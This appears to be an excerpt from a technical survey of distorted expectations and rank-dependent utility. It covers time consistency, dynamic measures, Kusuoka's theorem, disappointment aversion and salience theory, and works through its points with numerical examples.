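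In Laeven and Stadje's theory, φ need not be convex, so it can have the inverse-S shape. But they have to weaken Yaari's independence axiom, because adding a comonotonic gamble can reduce ambiguity even if it hedges no risk. In their example, urns A and B hold 25 balls each, and 25 of the 50 balls are red and 25 are black. One bet pays $100 if a random number from 1 to 25 is no greater than the number of red balls in A. A second bet uses the same random number and the number of red balls in B. Each bet pays only if the random number is low enough, so the bets are comonotonic for any given division of the balls. But the urns always hold 25 red balls in total, so the two bets together have a mean of $100 whatever the division. Laeven and Stadje therefore require independence only when the added gamble has known probabilities.

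### Is there anything to be uncertain about?

Laeven and Stadje object to the worst-case interpretation of expected shortfall because, if P is known, it is unclear why anyone would consider other measures. Banks often calculate expected shortfall from a distribution that they take as given, so they face risk rather than ambiguity, and the interpretation is "formally correct" but may be unnatural.

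The core also does not depend on how much evidence supports the original probabilities. With φ(p) = p², the core gives an event with original probability ½ a range of probabilities from ¼ to ¾, whether the ½ is a guess or comes from a million tosses. Someone who doubted a coin's fairness would presumably narrow the range as the tosses accumulated.

Maxmin expected utility also gives no reason to distort known probabilities. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, people value gambles with known probabilities by ordinary expected utility, so the framework does not explain the Allais choices, as Laeven and Stadje point out. Gilboa observed that Schmeidler's capacities may also explain some paradoxes with known probabilities, although that was not the main reason for developing them.

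One reply is that outside casinos, P is always an estimate, and a pessimistic φ adds a margin for error. In *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, Wang and Ziegel (2018) consider it usually unrealistic to assume that a risk's distribution can be obtained accurately, and they show how the Basel banking rules allow for this. Banks calculate expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of cases, then recalculate it with data from the most severe year in a record going back to 2007 or earlier. In effect, they take the maximum over a set of distributions. The rules also average this result with one calculated as if interest rates, share prices, currencies and other classes of risk were comonotonic, which is the worst way they could be related.

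These rules support caution about models, but they are evidence that φ does not express that caution. The regulators chose a pessimistic distortion and still added a set of alternative distributions based on data. The core of expected shortfall depends only on P and α, so it is no larger for a bank with three years of data than for one with thirty.

Another reply is that the formula does not imply any particular motive. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem describes a class of behaviour compactly but does not explain it, and that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot establish the reasons for it. *Spectral measures of risk* maps an investor's subjective risk aversion onto a coherent measure, and back again, without assuming that the investor doubts the probabilities. Dean and Ortoleva, however, give an equivalent form of their model in which people treat lotteries with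 known odds as if they were ambiguous. A person told that the chance of winning is one half might imagine that a random number between 0 and 1 decides the outcome, and consider several distributions for it, all of which favour the losing numbers.

The two motives can still lead to different choices if people can randomize. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays 100 if it lands tails, and values each at 25. This fits a dual agent with φ(p) = p², and it also fits a maxmin agent with linear utility who thinks the chance of heads could be anything from ¼ to ¾. Now let a second fair coin decide which side to bet on. The dual agent still has a one-in-two chance of winning and still values the bet at 25. The maxmin agent thinks the second coin makes the chance of winning one half whatever the first coin is like, and so values the bet at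 50. But this agent trusts the second coin and doubts the first, although both have the same known odds.

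## The weights as a probability model that can be updated over time

The attitude and worst-case readings both concern a gamble that someone values once, but many gambles unfold in stages, and people revise ordinary probabilities as news arrives. Ma and colleagues treat distorted probabilities as a model that people can revise in the same way. They build one for a quantity that moves over time, such as a share price, but it correctly values only gambles that pay more when the quantity is higher.

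### Valuing a gamble one step at a time

Ordinary expectations have the tower property, which means that averaging tomorrow's conditional expectations gives today's expectation. We can therefore value a multi-stage gamble backward from its end, one stage at a time, and get the same answer as valuing it all at once.

Ma and colleagues show that a distorted expectation violates the tower property if it is updated in the obvious way, by applying the same φ to the conditional probabilities at each date. In their example, a walk starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on each of two fair coin tosses, so it ends at −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Let φ(p) = p².

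Valuing the walk directly turns its ¾ chance of ending at 0 or higher into 9/16 and its ¼ chance of ending at 2 into 1/16, so the weights on −2, 0 and 2 are 7/16, 1/2 and 1/16. Valuing it one toss at a time gives weight ¼ to the better side of each toss and ¾ to the worse side. The weight on −2 is then (¾)² = 9/16 and the weight on 2 is (¼)² = 1/16, which leaves 3/8 for 0.

Suppose a gamble pays 0, 80 or 160 when the walk ends at −2, 0 or 2. Valued directly, it is worth 50. Valued one step at a time, it is worth 100 after an up move and 20 after a down move, so its value at the start is ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 20 = 40.

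Using p² means taking the worse of two draws, so the direct method draws two complete walks and keeps the worse one, while the stepwise method draws twice at every toss and keeps the worse result. Over 100 tosses, the direct value of the final position is about −5.6 and the stepwise value is −50.

The only continuous φ for which the direct and stepwise values always agree is φ(p) = p. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two independent events with probabilities p and q both happen. Its direct value is φ(pq) and its stepwise value is φ(p)φ(q), and these agree for all p and q only if φ(p) = pᵃ for some a. A bet that pays 1 unless both events happen imposes the same condition on the dual function, so 1 − φ(1 − p) = pᵇ for some b. Together these require (1 − p)ᵃ + pᵇ = 1 for every p, which holds only when a and b are both 1. Among discontinuous functions, the one that counts only the lowest payout also makes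 the two values agree, because taking the lowest payout at each step gives the lowest payout overall.

For gains and a convex φ, today's distorted expectation is still never above the ordinary mean of tomorrow's distorted expectations. In the example, tomorrow's values are 100 and 20, with a mean of 60, and today's value is 50. The inequality holds because today's chance of reaching a layer is the average of tomorrow's chances, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) proves the corresponding inequality for the running maximum of a loss and a concave distortion, and the same argument works here.

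One could also accept the stepwise value of 40 as correct. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that any sequence of suitable one-period risk measures defines a time-consistent measure over many periods. But the value then depends on when people learn about the outcome. The gamble is worth 50 if someone hears only the final result and 40 if they hear the tosses one by one, although the payouts and their probabilities are the same. Anyone who wants the value to depend only on the final distribution has to give up the stepwise method.

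### One measure for every date

We could instead take the distorted probability of the final position and update it by the usual rules of conditional probability. This has the tower property and values the gamble at 50. But it divides the weight on 0 equally between the two paths that lead there, so the first toss comes up with probability 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16, whereas a bet on the first toss alone should have a weight of φ(½) = ¼.

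Ma and colleagues therefore look for a single measure, Q, that gives the position's distorted expectations at every date. This tree has only one such measure. The first up move must have probability 1/4. The path that goes up twice must have weight 1/16, so a second up move has probability (1/16) ÷ (1/4) = 1/4. The path that goes down twice must have weight 7/16, so a second down move has probability (7/16) ÷ (3/4) = 7/12, which leaves 5/12 for an up move after a down move. The weight on 0 is then 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 5/12 = 1/2, as required.

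| Position | Chance of an up move, from φ applied afresh | Chance of an up move under Q | Stepwise value of the gamble | Value under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 40 | 50 |
| After an up move | 1/4 | 1/4 | 100 | 100 |
| After a down move | 1/4 | 5/12 | 20 | 33.3 |

The distortion now depends on the date and the state, since an even chance counts as ¼ on the first toss and after an up move, but as 5/12 after a down move. This difference comes from how the paths rank. If we rank the four paths from best to worst, with the first toss breaking the tie at 0, their weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. After an up move, the two best paths remain, with weights in the ratio 1 to 3. After a down move, the two worst remain, and their weights are proportionally closer, in the ratio 5 to 7.

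Ma and colleagues defend the dependence on dates by noting that people may feel very differently about a catastrophe tomorrow and an equally likely one ten years away. This makes it plausible that φ varies with the horizon, but the value 5/12 comes only from solving for consistency.

The same calculation works on longer trees in which the process moves from each position to one of two neighbouring positions at the next date. Fix a position, and let B be the chance, seen from the start, that the process is there or higher, and A the chance that it is strictly higher. Let C be the chance that at the next date it is at the upper of the two following positions or above. To get that far, the process must already be above the fixed position, or be there and move up. Under Q the same must be true of the distorted chances, so the probability of an up move is

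q = (φ(C) − φ(A)) / (φ(B) − φ(A)).

After a down move in the example, A = ½, B = 1 and C = ¾, which gives q = 5/12.

Ma and colleagues also allow a different initial distortion function for each date, in which case φ(C) uses the next date's function. They prove that if φ(C) lies strictly between φ(A) and φ(B) at every position, there is exactly one time-consistent way to distort the conditional probabilities that occur in the tree, and the resulting values are ordinary conditional expectations under Q. The condition always holds if φ is the same for all dates, because C lies between A and B. It fails if pessimism increases too quickly with the horizon. With p² for the first date and p⁵ for the second, φ(C) after a down move is about 0.237, which is below φ(A) = 0.25, so the up move would need a negative probability.

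For processes that move continuously, Ma and colleagues let the tree's steps shrink. Suppose the process has a volatility of 1 and φ doesn't change with time. Q then changes only the drift, the average rate at which the process moves, and it does so by

−½ ρ(x) φ″(p) / φ′(p),

where ρ is the density of the process at x, and p is the chance that it is at least x at that date. A convex φ has a positive second derivative, so pessimism lowers the drift. For a process with no drift of its own and the Wang transform, the new drift is −λ/(2√t), which adds up to −λ√t by time t. This is the shift of λ standard deviations that the transform produces over a single period. Half of it occurs in the first quarter of the time, and the drift grows without limit as t approaches 0.

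In continuous time, Q is unique only if we also require it to leave the volatility unchanged. Ma and colleagues find other measures that fit the initial distortions, but these can give positive probability to events that are impossible under P. They consider such extreme distortion unreasonable in practice.

### The likeness to risk-neutral pricing

Ma and colleagues compare their method to the one traders use to value options. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 120 or 90 tomorrow, and the interest rate is zero. The share's expected price tomorrow is 100 if the probability of a rise is ⅓. Traders call this the risk-neutral probability and use it whatever the true probability is. An option to buy the share at 100 pays 20 if the price rises and nothing if it falls, so its price is 20/3, or about 6.7. Over several days, traders find a risk-neutral probability for every branch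 of the tree of possible prices and work backward from the final payoffs.

Both methods solve for the branch probabilities that reproduce known values and then take ordinary averages. Risk-neutral probabilities come from market prices, and anyone who could trade the option at a price other than the resulting average could make a riskless profit by also trading the share. This argument applies to every payoff on the tree, including the right to sell the share, which pays more when the price falls. The probabilities in Q come from one person's values for bets that the process will reach a given level, but nothing forces that person to value other bets consistently with them.

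### Gambles that Q misvalues

Suppose the coin walk's payouts are reversed, so that the gamble pays 160, 80 or 0 when the walk ends at −2, 0 or 2. Its distribution is unchanged, so its distorted expectation is still 50, but its mean under Q is 160 × 7/16 + 80 × 1/2 = 110. Ma and colleagues show that decreasing functions need their own measure. Under that measure, an up move here has probability ¾ at the start, 7/12 after an up move and ¾ after a down move. No single set of dynamic distortions works for both increasing and decreasing functions.

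A gamble that pays 80 only if the walk ends at 0 is neither increasing nor decreasing. Its distorted expectation is 80 × ¼ = 20, but its mean under Q is 40. One can construct a special measure for such a gamble, but Ma and colleagues consider that measure too specific to be desirable.

Even for increasing functions, the method can fail if branches cross. Suppose the first toss leads to 1 or −1 as before, but the process then moves from 1 to 2 or −1, and from −1 to 1 or −2. Every move has probability ½. The four final positions, from best to worst, have weights 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The paths that start with an up move end at 2 or −1, so together they have weight 1/16 + 5/16 = 3/8. But a bet on the first toss gives an up move weight ¼, and no single measure can assign it both weights. In the original walk, a better first toss never led to a worse final position, so the rankings at the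 two dates agreed.

### When people can choose

In a decision problem, the ranking depends on what people do. Rosas and colleagues study an agent that takes a series of actions and collects a total return at the end. People usually solve such problems with the Bellman equation, which finds the best action at each date from the values of the situations that could follow. Rosas and colleagues prove that the equation works if the dynamics, the return and the method of averaging over uncertainty each break up into steps in compatible ways. Distorted expectations meet one of the two requirements on averaging, because adding a sure reward raises the value by the same amount. They generally fail the other, a version of the tower property.

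Rosas and colleagues restore the recursion by replacing the probabilities of the possible histories with distorted ones and taking ordinary expectations. However, the distorted probabilities depend on how the return ranks the histories. In the coin walk, suppose someone has seen a down move and will win 80 if the second toss is up. They must assign up a probability of 5/12. If they bet on down instead, the worst path becomes down and then up, and they must assign up a probability of 7/12. An agent therefore cannot fix the distorted probabilities first and then use them to search for the best plan.

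He, Strub and Zariphopoulou (2021), in *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria*, ask which distortions let an investor stay consistent anyway. Their investor trades continuously in shares whose expected returns and volatilities follow a known schedule, and has a utility function and a distortion function for every pair of dates. A consistent plan is one that remains the best choice whenever the investor reconsiders it, with its value preserved along the way. Write A for the market price of risk multiplied by the square root of the time from one date to the other, if that price is constant. They prove that there are only two cases. In the first, the distortion is a Wang transform,

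φ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − (1 − γ)A),

with the same γ for every pair of dates. In the second, φ(p) is never above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − A), and the investor never buys any shares.

The investor is pessimistic when γ is below 1 and optimistic when it is above 1. With γ = 0.5 and a market price of risk of 0.25 a year, an event four years away with probability 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.40, and one a year away with the same probability gets about 0.45. The distortion must shrink as the end date approaches. If the distortion for a given end date doesn't depend on when the investor starts, the investor either doesn't distort probabilities or holds no shares.

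The consistent investor acts like an expected utility maximizer who believes that each share's return above the riskless rate is γ times the true figure. With logarithmic utility, the investor would put 125% of their wealth in a share with an extra return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20% if there were no distortion, and 62.5% if γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, the distorted measure is the risk-neutral one, under which shares earn only the riskless rate on average.

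The Wang transform is special because the price of money over two periods is the product of the prices over each. Roughly, the best plan chooses final wealth so that its marginal utility in each state is proportional to the price of money in that state divided by the state's factor φ′. If utility stays the same, plans made at different dates agree only if this ratio also multiplies across periods, which makes φ′ a power of the price. In this market the price is lognormally distributed, so a power of the price gives the Wang transform.

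He and colleagues then allow utility to change over time too, starting from any initial utility and distortion functions. If the investor buys any shares, a consistent continuation exists only when the initial distortion belongs to Wang's family, and the investor's aversion to risk must rise or fall in proportion to γ. The restriction to Wang's family excludes p², for which Ma and colleagues could build a measure on a given process. It also excludes every inverse-S function, since each of Wang's functions is either convex throughout or concave throughout. The two results are compatible because the investor chooses how wealth will vary but doesn't control the share price.

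In *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, Angoshtari and Duan (2024) study an investor who plans only a short period ahead. The investor receives a new distortion function each period and adjusts the utility function to match. Angoshtari and Duan prove that suitable utility functions exist if the market is complete within each period, and they find these functions by solving an integral equation.

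### Distortions that depend on information

If φ must vary with the state, one can also start with a φ that depends on what a person has learned, so that the value of a gamble depends on it too. Aldalbahi and Grigorova (2025) do this for losses in *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity*, and their results carry over to gains. They prove that the value is still additive for comonotonic gambles, and that much the same conditions characterize these values and ordinary distorted expectations. They also allow a capacity in place of P.

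Their function acts on the original probabilities, so news can change a value only by changing φ. In the coin walk, we can choose φ separately for each result of the first toss so that the gamble on 0, 80 and 160 has the same values as under Q. After an up move, φ(¾) = 1 and φ(¼) = ¼ give 100. After a down move, φ(¾) = 5/12 and φ(¼) = 0 give 33.3. But the gamble with the reversed payouts has the same original distribution, so it is also worth 100 after an up move, even though it can then pay at most 80. This approach therefore suits news that changes someone's mood or caution better than news about the gamble itself. Their conditions also do not link tomorrow's values to today's, so they do not ensure the tower property.

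### Precommitment and replanning

Most research on investment keeps φ fixed and accepts that plans will change. In *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*, Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020) use a ten-step tree to show why they change. At the start, the chance of reaching the top is 1 in 1,024. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the inverse-S function pᵞ/(pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ), where γ is now a parameter of the curve. With γ = 0.61, this function gives that chance a weight of about 0.014, almost fifteen times its probability. After nine up moves the chance is ½ and its weight is 0.42, below its probability. Someone who bought the gamble for its small chance of a large prize may therefore want to sell it when one more up move would win the prize.

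Hu and colleagues take three ways people deal with this from the economist Robert Strotz (1955). Naive planners do not notice the problem and choose whatever looks best at each moment. Precommitters choose once and bind themselves to the plan. Sophisticated planners cannot bind themselves, so they choose the best plan they will actually follow.

In the coin walk with φ(p) = p², suppose that someone who holds the gamble on 0, 80 and 160 can sell it for 45 at the start, or for 25 after a down move. At the start, keeping it to the end is worth 50. Selling only after a down move gives payoffs of 25, 80 or 160, which are worth 25 + 55 × ¼ + 80 × 1/16 = 43.75 at the start. But after a down move, the gamble is worth only 20 if the holder applies φ to the probabilities of the remaining move, so they sell for 25.

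| Planner | At the start | After a down move | Value at the start of what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitter | Refuses 45 | Keeps the gamble | 50 |
| Naive | Refuses 45, expecting to keep the gamble | Sells for 25 | 43.75 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts 45, expecting to sell later otherwise | | 45 |

The naive planner does worst when judged by the preferences held at the first date. If a planner updates with Q, they value the gamble at 33.3 after a down move and refuse 25. The precommitter also refuses 25, but only by being bound to that choice.

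Some recent studies calculate what these planners would do in financial markets. *Behavioral Participating Insurance* (2026) finds that if an insurer distorts probabilities, its best investment plan depends on when it starts optimizing, whereas without distortion only the time remaining matters. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* compares all three types of investor, using a function that gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes and is linear in between. In its model, the precommitted investor sells after losses, which gives a small chance of a large gain.

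Hu and colleagues solve the problem for the sophisticated investor. They look for a strategy that no later self would gain by briefly deviating from. The resulting final wealth has the same form as under expected utility, except that the market price of risk is multiplied by a factor that varies with time. This factor depends on φ and the market but not on the utility function, and when it is below 1 the investor takes less risk. It plays much the same role as γ for He, Strub and Zariphopoulou's investor, but here φ can have an inverse-S shape, because later selves only have to accept the plan, even if they don't think it is the best one available.

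## What is lost when the distortion changes with the random variable

Consistency over time made the distortion vary with the date and the state. One can go further and let it vary with the gamble itself. With a fixed φ, Q_X already depends on X, but only through the order in which X ranks the states. Now give each gamble X its own distortion function, φ_X, so that its value is

V[X] = ∫₀^∞ φ_X(P(X ≥ x)) dx.

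The distorted expectation of X is still an ordinary average of its payouts, under a probability measure built from φ_X in the usual way. But two gambles that rank the states in the same order may now have different measures, and most of the earlier results relied on the measure being the same for both.

### A formula that fits any valuation

Without limits on φ_X, the formula excludes almost nothing. Let X have lowest payout m and highest payout M, and let φ_X(p) = pᵃ for some positive a. The value of X is then

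m + ∫ₘᴹ P(X ≥ x)ᵃ dx.

For x between m and M, the probability in the integral lies strictly between 0 and 1. Raising it to a power close to 0 brings it near 1, and raising it to a large power brings it near 0. As the power a increases, the value therefore falls continuously from M towards m and equals each number in between exactly once.

If each gamble X can have its own distortion φ_X, the claim that a person's values are distorted expectations means only that each value lies between the gamble's lowest and highest payouts. For example, the gamble that pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the value 50 × 0.5ᵃ + 50 × 0.2ᵃ, which is 14.5 when a = 2, about 60 when a = 0.46, and about 5 when a = 3.4. Someone who ignores probabilities and values every gamble halfway between its best and worst payouts would value this one at 50, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.64. If the chance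 of winning 100 drops to one in a million and the chance of 50 rises to make up the difference, this person still values the gamble at 50, which now corresponds to a ≈ 0.16. Someone else might value a bet that pays 10 on heads at 7 and a bet that pays 10 on tails at 2, although the coin is fair. These values are also distorted expectations, with φ_X(½) equal to 0.7 for the first bet and 0.2 for the second.

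The value of a gamble does not determine φ_X. A Wang transform with λ = 0.73 also values the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 at 14.5, but with weights of about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 instead of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. If φ is fixed, we can tell which distortion applies from the values of threshold bets on X, because those bets have the same distortion as X. If each bet has its own distortion, we cannot infer the weights of X from the bets.

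Diecidue and Wakker expect their general formula, in which the weights can depend on anything, to give predictions only after they restrict the weights. If the weights depend only on probability and rank, a single choice can show which of two weights is larger. Suppose someone is indifferent between a gamble that pays 10, 2 or 1 and another that pays 12, 2 or 0, and the middle payout then rises from 2 to 3 in both. The payouts keep their ranks, so the weights stay the same, and the person now prefers whichever gamble puts more weight on its middle payout. If φ_X can change whenever a payout does, we can't infer anything about either weight from that choice.

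### Dominance and additivity

Suppose one gamble pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, with φ_X(½) = 0.6, so its value is 6. Another pays 10 on heads and 1 on tails, with φ_X(½) = 0.5, so its value is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Both values are proper averages of the payouts, yet the person prefers the first gamble, which pays the same on heads and less on tails.

A fixed φ rules out this violation of dominance because the same increasing function acts on both gambles, but here each gamble has its own function. A distortion can still vary with the payouts without violating dominance if it varies slowly enough. The second gamble is worth 1 + 9φ_X(½), which is at least 6 as long as its φ_X(½) is at least 5/9, about 0.556.

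Additivity for comonotonic gambles is lost more easily. Suppose a cautious person computes two distorted expectations of every gamble and takes the smaller. The first uses the distortion function p². The second is 70% of the mean plus 30% of the lowest payout, so its distortion function is 0.7p for p below 1 and 1 at p = 1. Let A be an event with probability 0.5 that lies inside an event B with probability 0.9.

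| Gamble | With p² | 70% mean plus 30% minimum | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A happens | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 if B happens | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both bets together | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The separate values add to 0.88, but the pair is worth 0.98. The bets cannot hedge each other, because B happens whenever A does. The extra 0.10 arises because the person values each separate bet with whichever distortion gives the lower value, but must use a single distortion for the pair. The measure for the pair gives A a weight of 0.35, although a bet on A alone is worth only 0.25. So Q_X no longer gives the right value to every increasing function of X.

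Wang and Ziegel find the same effect when a bank takes the worst expected shortfall over several scenarios. For example, suppose one of a bank's positions loses 100 if an event happens, and another loses 100 if a larger event containing it happens. The probabilities of the two events are 2% and 3% in one scenario, and 1% and 4% in the other. Over the worst 5% of cases, the average losses on the two positions are 40 and 60 in the first scenario and 20 and 80 in the second. The worst figures for the separate positions are 40 and 80, a total of 120, but the average loss on the combined position is 100 in both scenarios. Pooling therefore appears to reduce risk, even though the losses never offset each other. This does not happen with value at risk, because the scenario with the worst quantile for the total also has the worst quantile for each part.

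### Kusuoka's theorem

The cautious person's valuation is coherent and depends only on a gamble's distribution. *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures* (Kusuoka, 2001) proves that every valuation with these two properties is, in terms of gains, the lowest of a family of distorted expectations, each with a convex φ. The theorem covers bounded gambles when no state has positive probability, and it requires a mild continuity condition.

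Kusuoka builds the family from tail averages. Let T_α[X] be the average of X over its worst fraction α, so that T₁ is the mean and T₀ the lowest payout. A mixture of tail averages is a distorted expectation, and the valuation of X is the lowest value among a given set of mixtures. The 70/30 rule is a mixture of T₁ and T₀. The function p² corresponds to a mixture of all the tail averages, with density 2α on T_α. For X uniform on [0,1], T_α is α/2, and the integral of 2α × α/2 from 0 to 1 is ⅓, as before.

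The proof starts from the fact that a coherent valuation is the lowest mean over some set of measures. If the value depends only on the distribution, rearranging the payouts of X among equally likely states cannot change it. For each measure Q in the set, consider the least favourable arrangement, which puts the lowest payouts in the states whose probabilities Q raises the most. The value cannot exceed the mean of X under Q in this arrangement. That mean is a distorted expectation, since the ratios of Q to P, sorted so that the largest fall on the worst payouts, are the factors φ′ of a convex φ. The value also cannot be lower than the smallest of these means, because the actual mean of X under each Q is at least the mean in the least favourable arrangement.

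The triangle of three measures in the earlier discussion of the core fails the condition on distributions, because two gambles with the same distribution had different lowest means over it. Including every rearrangement of these measures adds the other three corners of the hexagon. The single distortion p² gives the lowest mean over the hexagon, but other sets require several distortions.

The minimum still respects dominance, because if X dominates Y, every distortion in the family values X at least as highly as Y. The choice of φ_X still depends only on the distribution of X, and combining gambles never lowers their total value. Additivity for comonotonic gambles is generally lost. Kusuoka proves that it holds only if one mixture suffices for all gambles. The distortion that gives the lowest value for a sum of comonotonic gambles gives each part a value no lower than that part's own minimum.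 If the minimum values add, it must give each part exactly its minimum. We can construct comonotonic gambles with any finite list of distributions, so a single distortion gives the minimum for all of them, and a limiting argument extends this to every distribution.

The family is not unique. For instance, adding the ordinary mean to it never changes the minimum, because no convex distortion gives a value above the mean. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) studies minimal families and notes that when one mixture suffices, that mixture is unique. Still, any valuation that satisfies Kusuoka's conditions and is always at least as cautious as value at risk is also at least as cautious as expected shortfall at the same level.

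### Weights that depend on the gamble's own value

In the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, published in 1991, people compare each outcome with the value of the gamble that contains it. Outcomes below that value disappoint them and count for more. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, describe the theory as expected utility with one extra parameter, β. The probabilities of disappointing outcomes are multiplied by 1 + β, and all the weights are then divided by their total. Equivalently, the value v balances what the person stands to gain and lose relative to it:

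E[max(U(X) − v, 0)] = (1 + β) E[max(v − U(X), 0)].

With U(x) = x and β = 1, the gamble that pays 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is worth 23.3, because 0.3 × 26.7 + 0.2 × 76.7 equals 2 × 0.5 × 23.3. Only the payout of 0 is disappointing, and the weights on 0, 50 and 100 are 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13. If the top prize rises to 1,000, the gamble is worth 127.8. The payout of 50 is then disappointing too, so its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Under rank-dependent utility, every weight would stay the same.

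Here φ_X changes from gamble to gamble, but only through F, the chance of a disappointing outcome. Its graph is two straight lines, with slope 1/(1 + βF) for p up to 1 − F and slope (1 + β)/(1 + βF) after that.

The balance equation shows why dominance holds. If a gamble improves, the left side cannot fall and the right side cannot rise, so v cannot fall. The equation also implies the axiom that gives the betweenness theories their name, which says that if someone is indifferent between two gambles, a lottery over them is as good as either. Both gambles satisfy the equation at the same v, and for a given v both sides are linear in the probabilities, so the lottery satisfies it too.

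A person with rank-dependent preferences can violate the betweenness axiom. With φ(p) = p² and U(x) = x, a coin gamble on 30 or 10 is as good as a sure 15, but an even lottery between the gamble and the sure 15 is worth only 13.75. For a disappointment-averse person with β = 1 and the same U, the coin gamble is worth about 16.7, and so is an even lottery between the gamble and that sure amount.

Eddie Dekel's general betweenness theory of 1986 gives each level of value its own utility function, and a gamble's value is the level that equals its expected utility under that level's function. People thus judge gambles of equal value by expected utility under the same function. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed how to compute Gul's value without first knowing v. For each possible reference level z, their method leaves utilities up to z unchanged and divides the excess above z by 1 + β. It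 then finds the sure amount that is as good as the gamble under the new utility function. When β is positive, the value is the lowest of these amounts, so it is again a worst case, but over utility functions instead of probability measures. For the gamble on 0, 50 and 100, the reference levels 0, 10, 23.3, 50 and 100 give sure amounts of 35, 30, 23.3, 30 and 35.

The theory can also account for Allais's choices. With β = 1, people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second if 5 million has between 1.11 and 1.2 times the utility of 1 million. The range for rank-dependent utility with p² was much wider, from 1.21 to 2.99. A larger β widens the range for disappointment aversion.

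The values of comonotonic gambles again fail to add. With U(x) = x and β = 1, the bets on A and B from the table are worth 0.33 and 0.82 separately, a total of 1.15, but 1.2 together. When U is linear and β is positive, Gul's valuation is coherent and depends only on the distribution, so Kusuoka's theorem applies to it. The valuation is the lowest value, over all F, of a mixture that puts weight 1/(1 + βF) on the mean and the remaining weight on the average of the worst fraction F of outcomes.

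### Weights that depend on the alternative

Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, makes the weights depend on the other options available. People compare two options state by state and focus on the states where the payouts contrast most. A salience function measures this contrast. It increases as the two payouts move apart and decreases as both grow by the same amount. A common choice is the gap between the payouts divided by their sum plus a small constant. People rank the states by salience, multiply the probability of the most salient state by 1, the next by δ, the next by δ² and so on, then rescale the results to sum to one. The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1, and δ = 1 gives ordinary expected utility.

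With δ = ½ and linear utility, consider a coin gamble that pays 30 or 10. Against a sure 15, the contrast is larger when the gamble pays 30, so that outcome gets a weight of ⅔ and the gamble is worth 23.3. Against a sure 20, the contrast is larger when it pays 10, so that outcome gets the ⅔ weight and the gamble is worth 16.7. The person takes the gamble in the first case and refuses it in the second. The gamble's φ_X therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

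Both options in a comparison are evaluated with the same weights, so an option that pays more in every state always ranks higher. This is the only form of dominance that is preserved. Suppose three states are equally likely and the options pay as follows.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Z | 10 | 30 | 20 |

X, Y and Z have the same distribution. When the person compares X and Y, state 3 has the largest contrast and gets a weight of 4/7. Y pays 30 in that state and X pays 10, so the person values Y at 22.9 and X at 15.7 and prefers Y. For the same reason, they prefer Z to Y and X to Z, so their preferences form a cycle. They would pay 1 for each swap, and after three swaps they would hold X again and have lost 3 in every state. They also choose Y minus 1 over X, even though X stochastically dominates it because X and Y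 have the same distribution.

Salience theory still restricts choices, because the salience function and δ are the same for every pair of options. But a gamble no longer has a value independent of the option it is compared with, so choices can violate transitivity and stochastic dominance.

### Distortions that depend on the source of the uncertainty

Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, let φ_X vary for a different reason. Their decision maker has an estimated probability measure P for all events but fully trusts it only for some, such as the results of a lottery machine. In their example, an established share and a newly launched cryptocurrency have the same estimated distribution of weekly losses. Someone who trusts only the share's estimate may well prefer the share, and no single φ acting on P can represent that preference.

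One theory starts with matching probabilities. The matching probability of an event is the chance of winning that makes a trusted lottery as attractive as a bet on the event with the same prize. The person distorts matching probabilities with one function φ and then takes a Choquet integral of utility. Suppose φ(p) = p², utility is linear, and the person is as willing to bet on black in Ellsberg's unknown urn as on a lottery with a 40% chance of winning. A bet of 100 on black is then worth 16, while the same bet on the known urn is worth 25. If P gives black a probability of ½ in both urns, φ_X(½) is 0.16 for the bet on the unknown urn and 0.25 for the bet on the known urn.

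Van Oosten and Wang prove that their theory always has such a representation if the person disregards differences between gambles on events with probability zero under P. The functions φ_X must satisfy three conditions:

- If one event contains another, the distortion for a bet on the larger event is at least as high at every probability as the distortion for a bet on the smaller one.
- Each φ_X is continuous over the probabilities with which X exceeds the various amounts.
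- If X and Y are comonotonic, φ_X and φ_Y are equal at every probability that occurs in both gambles.

If X and Y are comonotonic, one of the events "X exceeds x" and "Y exceeds y" always contains the other. If the two events also have the same probability, they are the same event, apart from states with probability zero. The last condition therefore makes φ_X(P(A)) depend only on the event A, which turns it back into a capacity. As a result, utilities still add for comonotonic gambles, and gambles that rank the states the same way can still share a measure.

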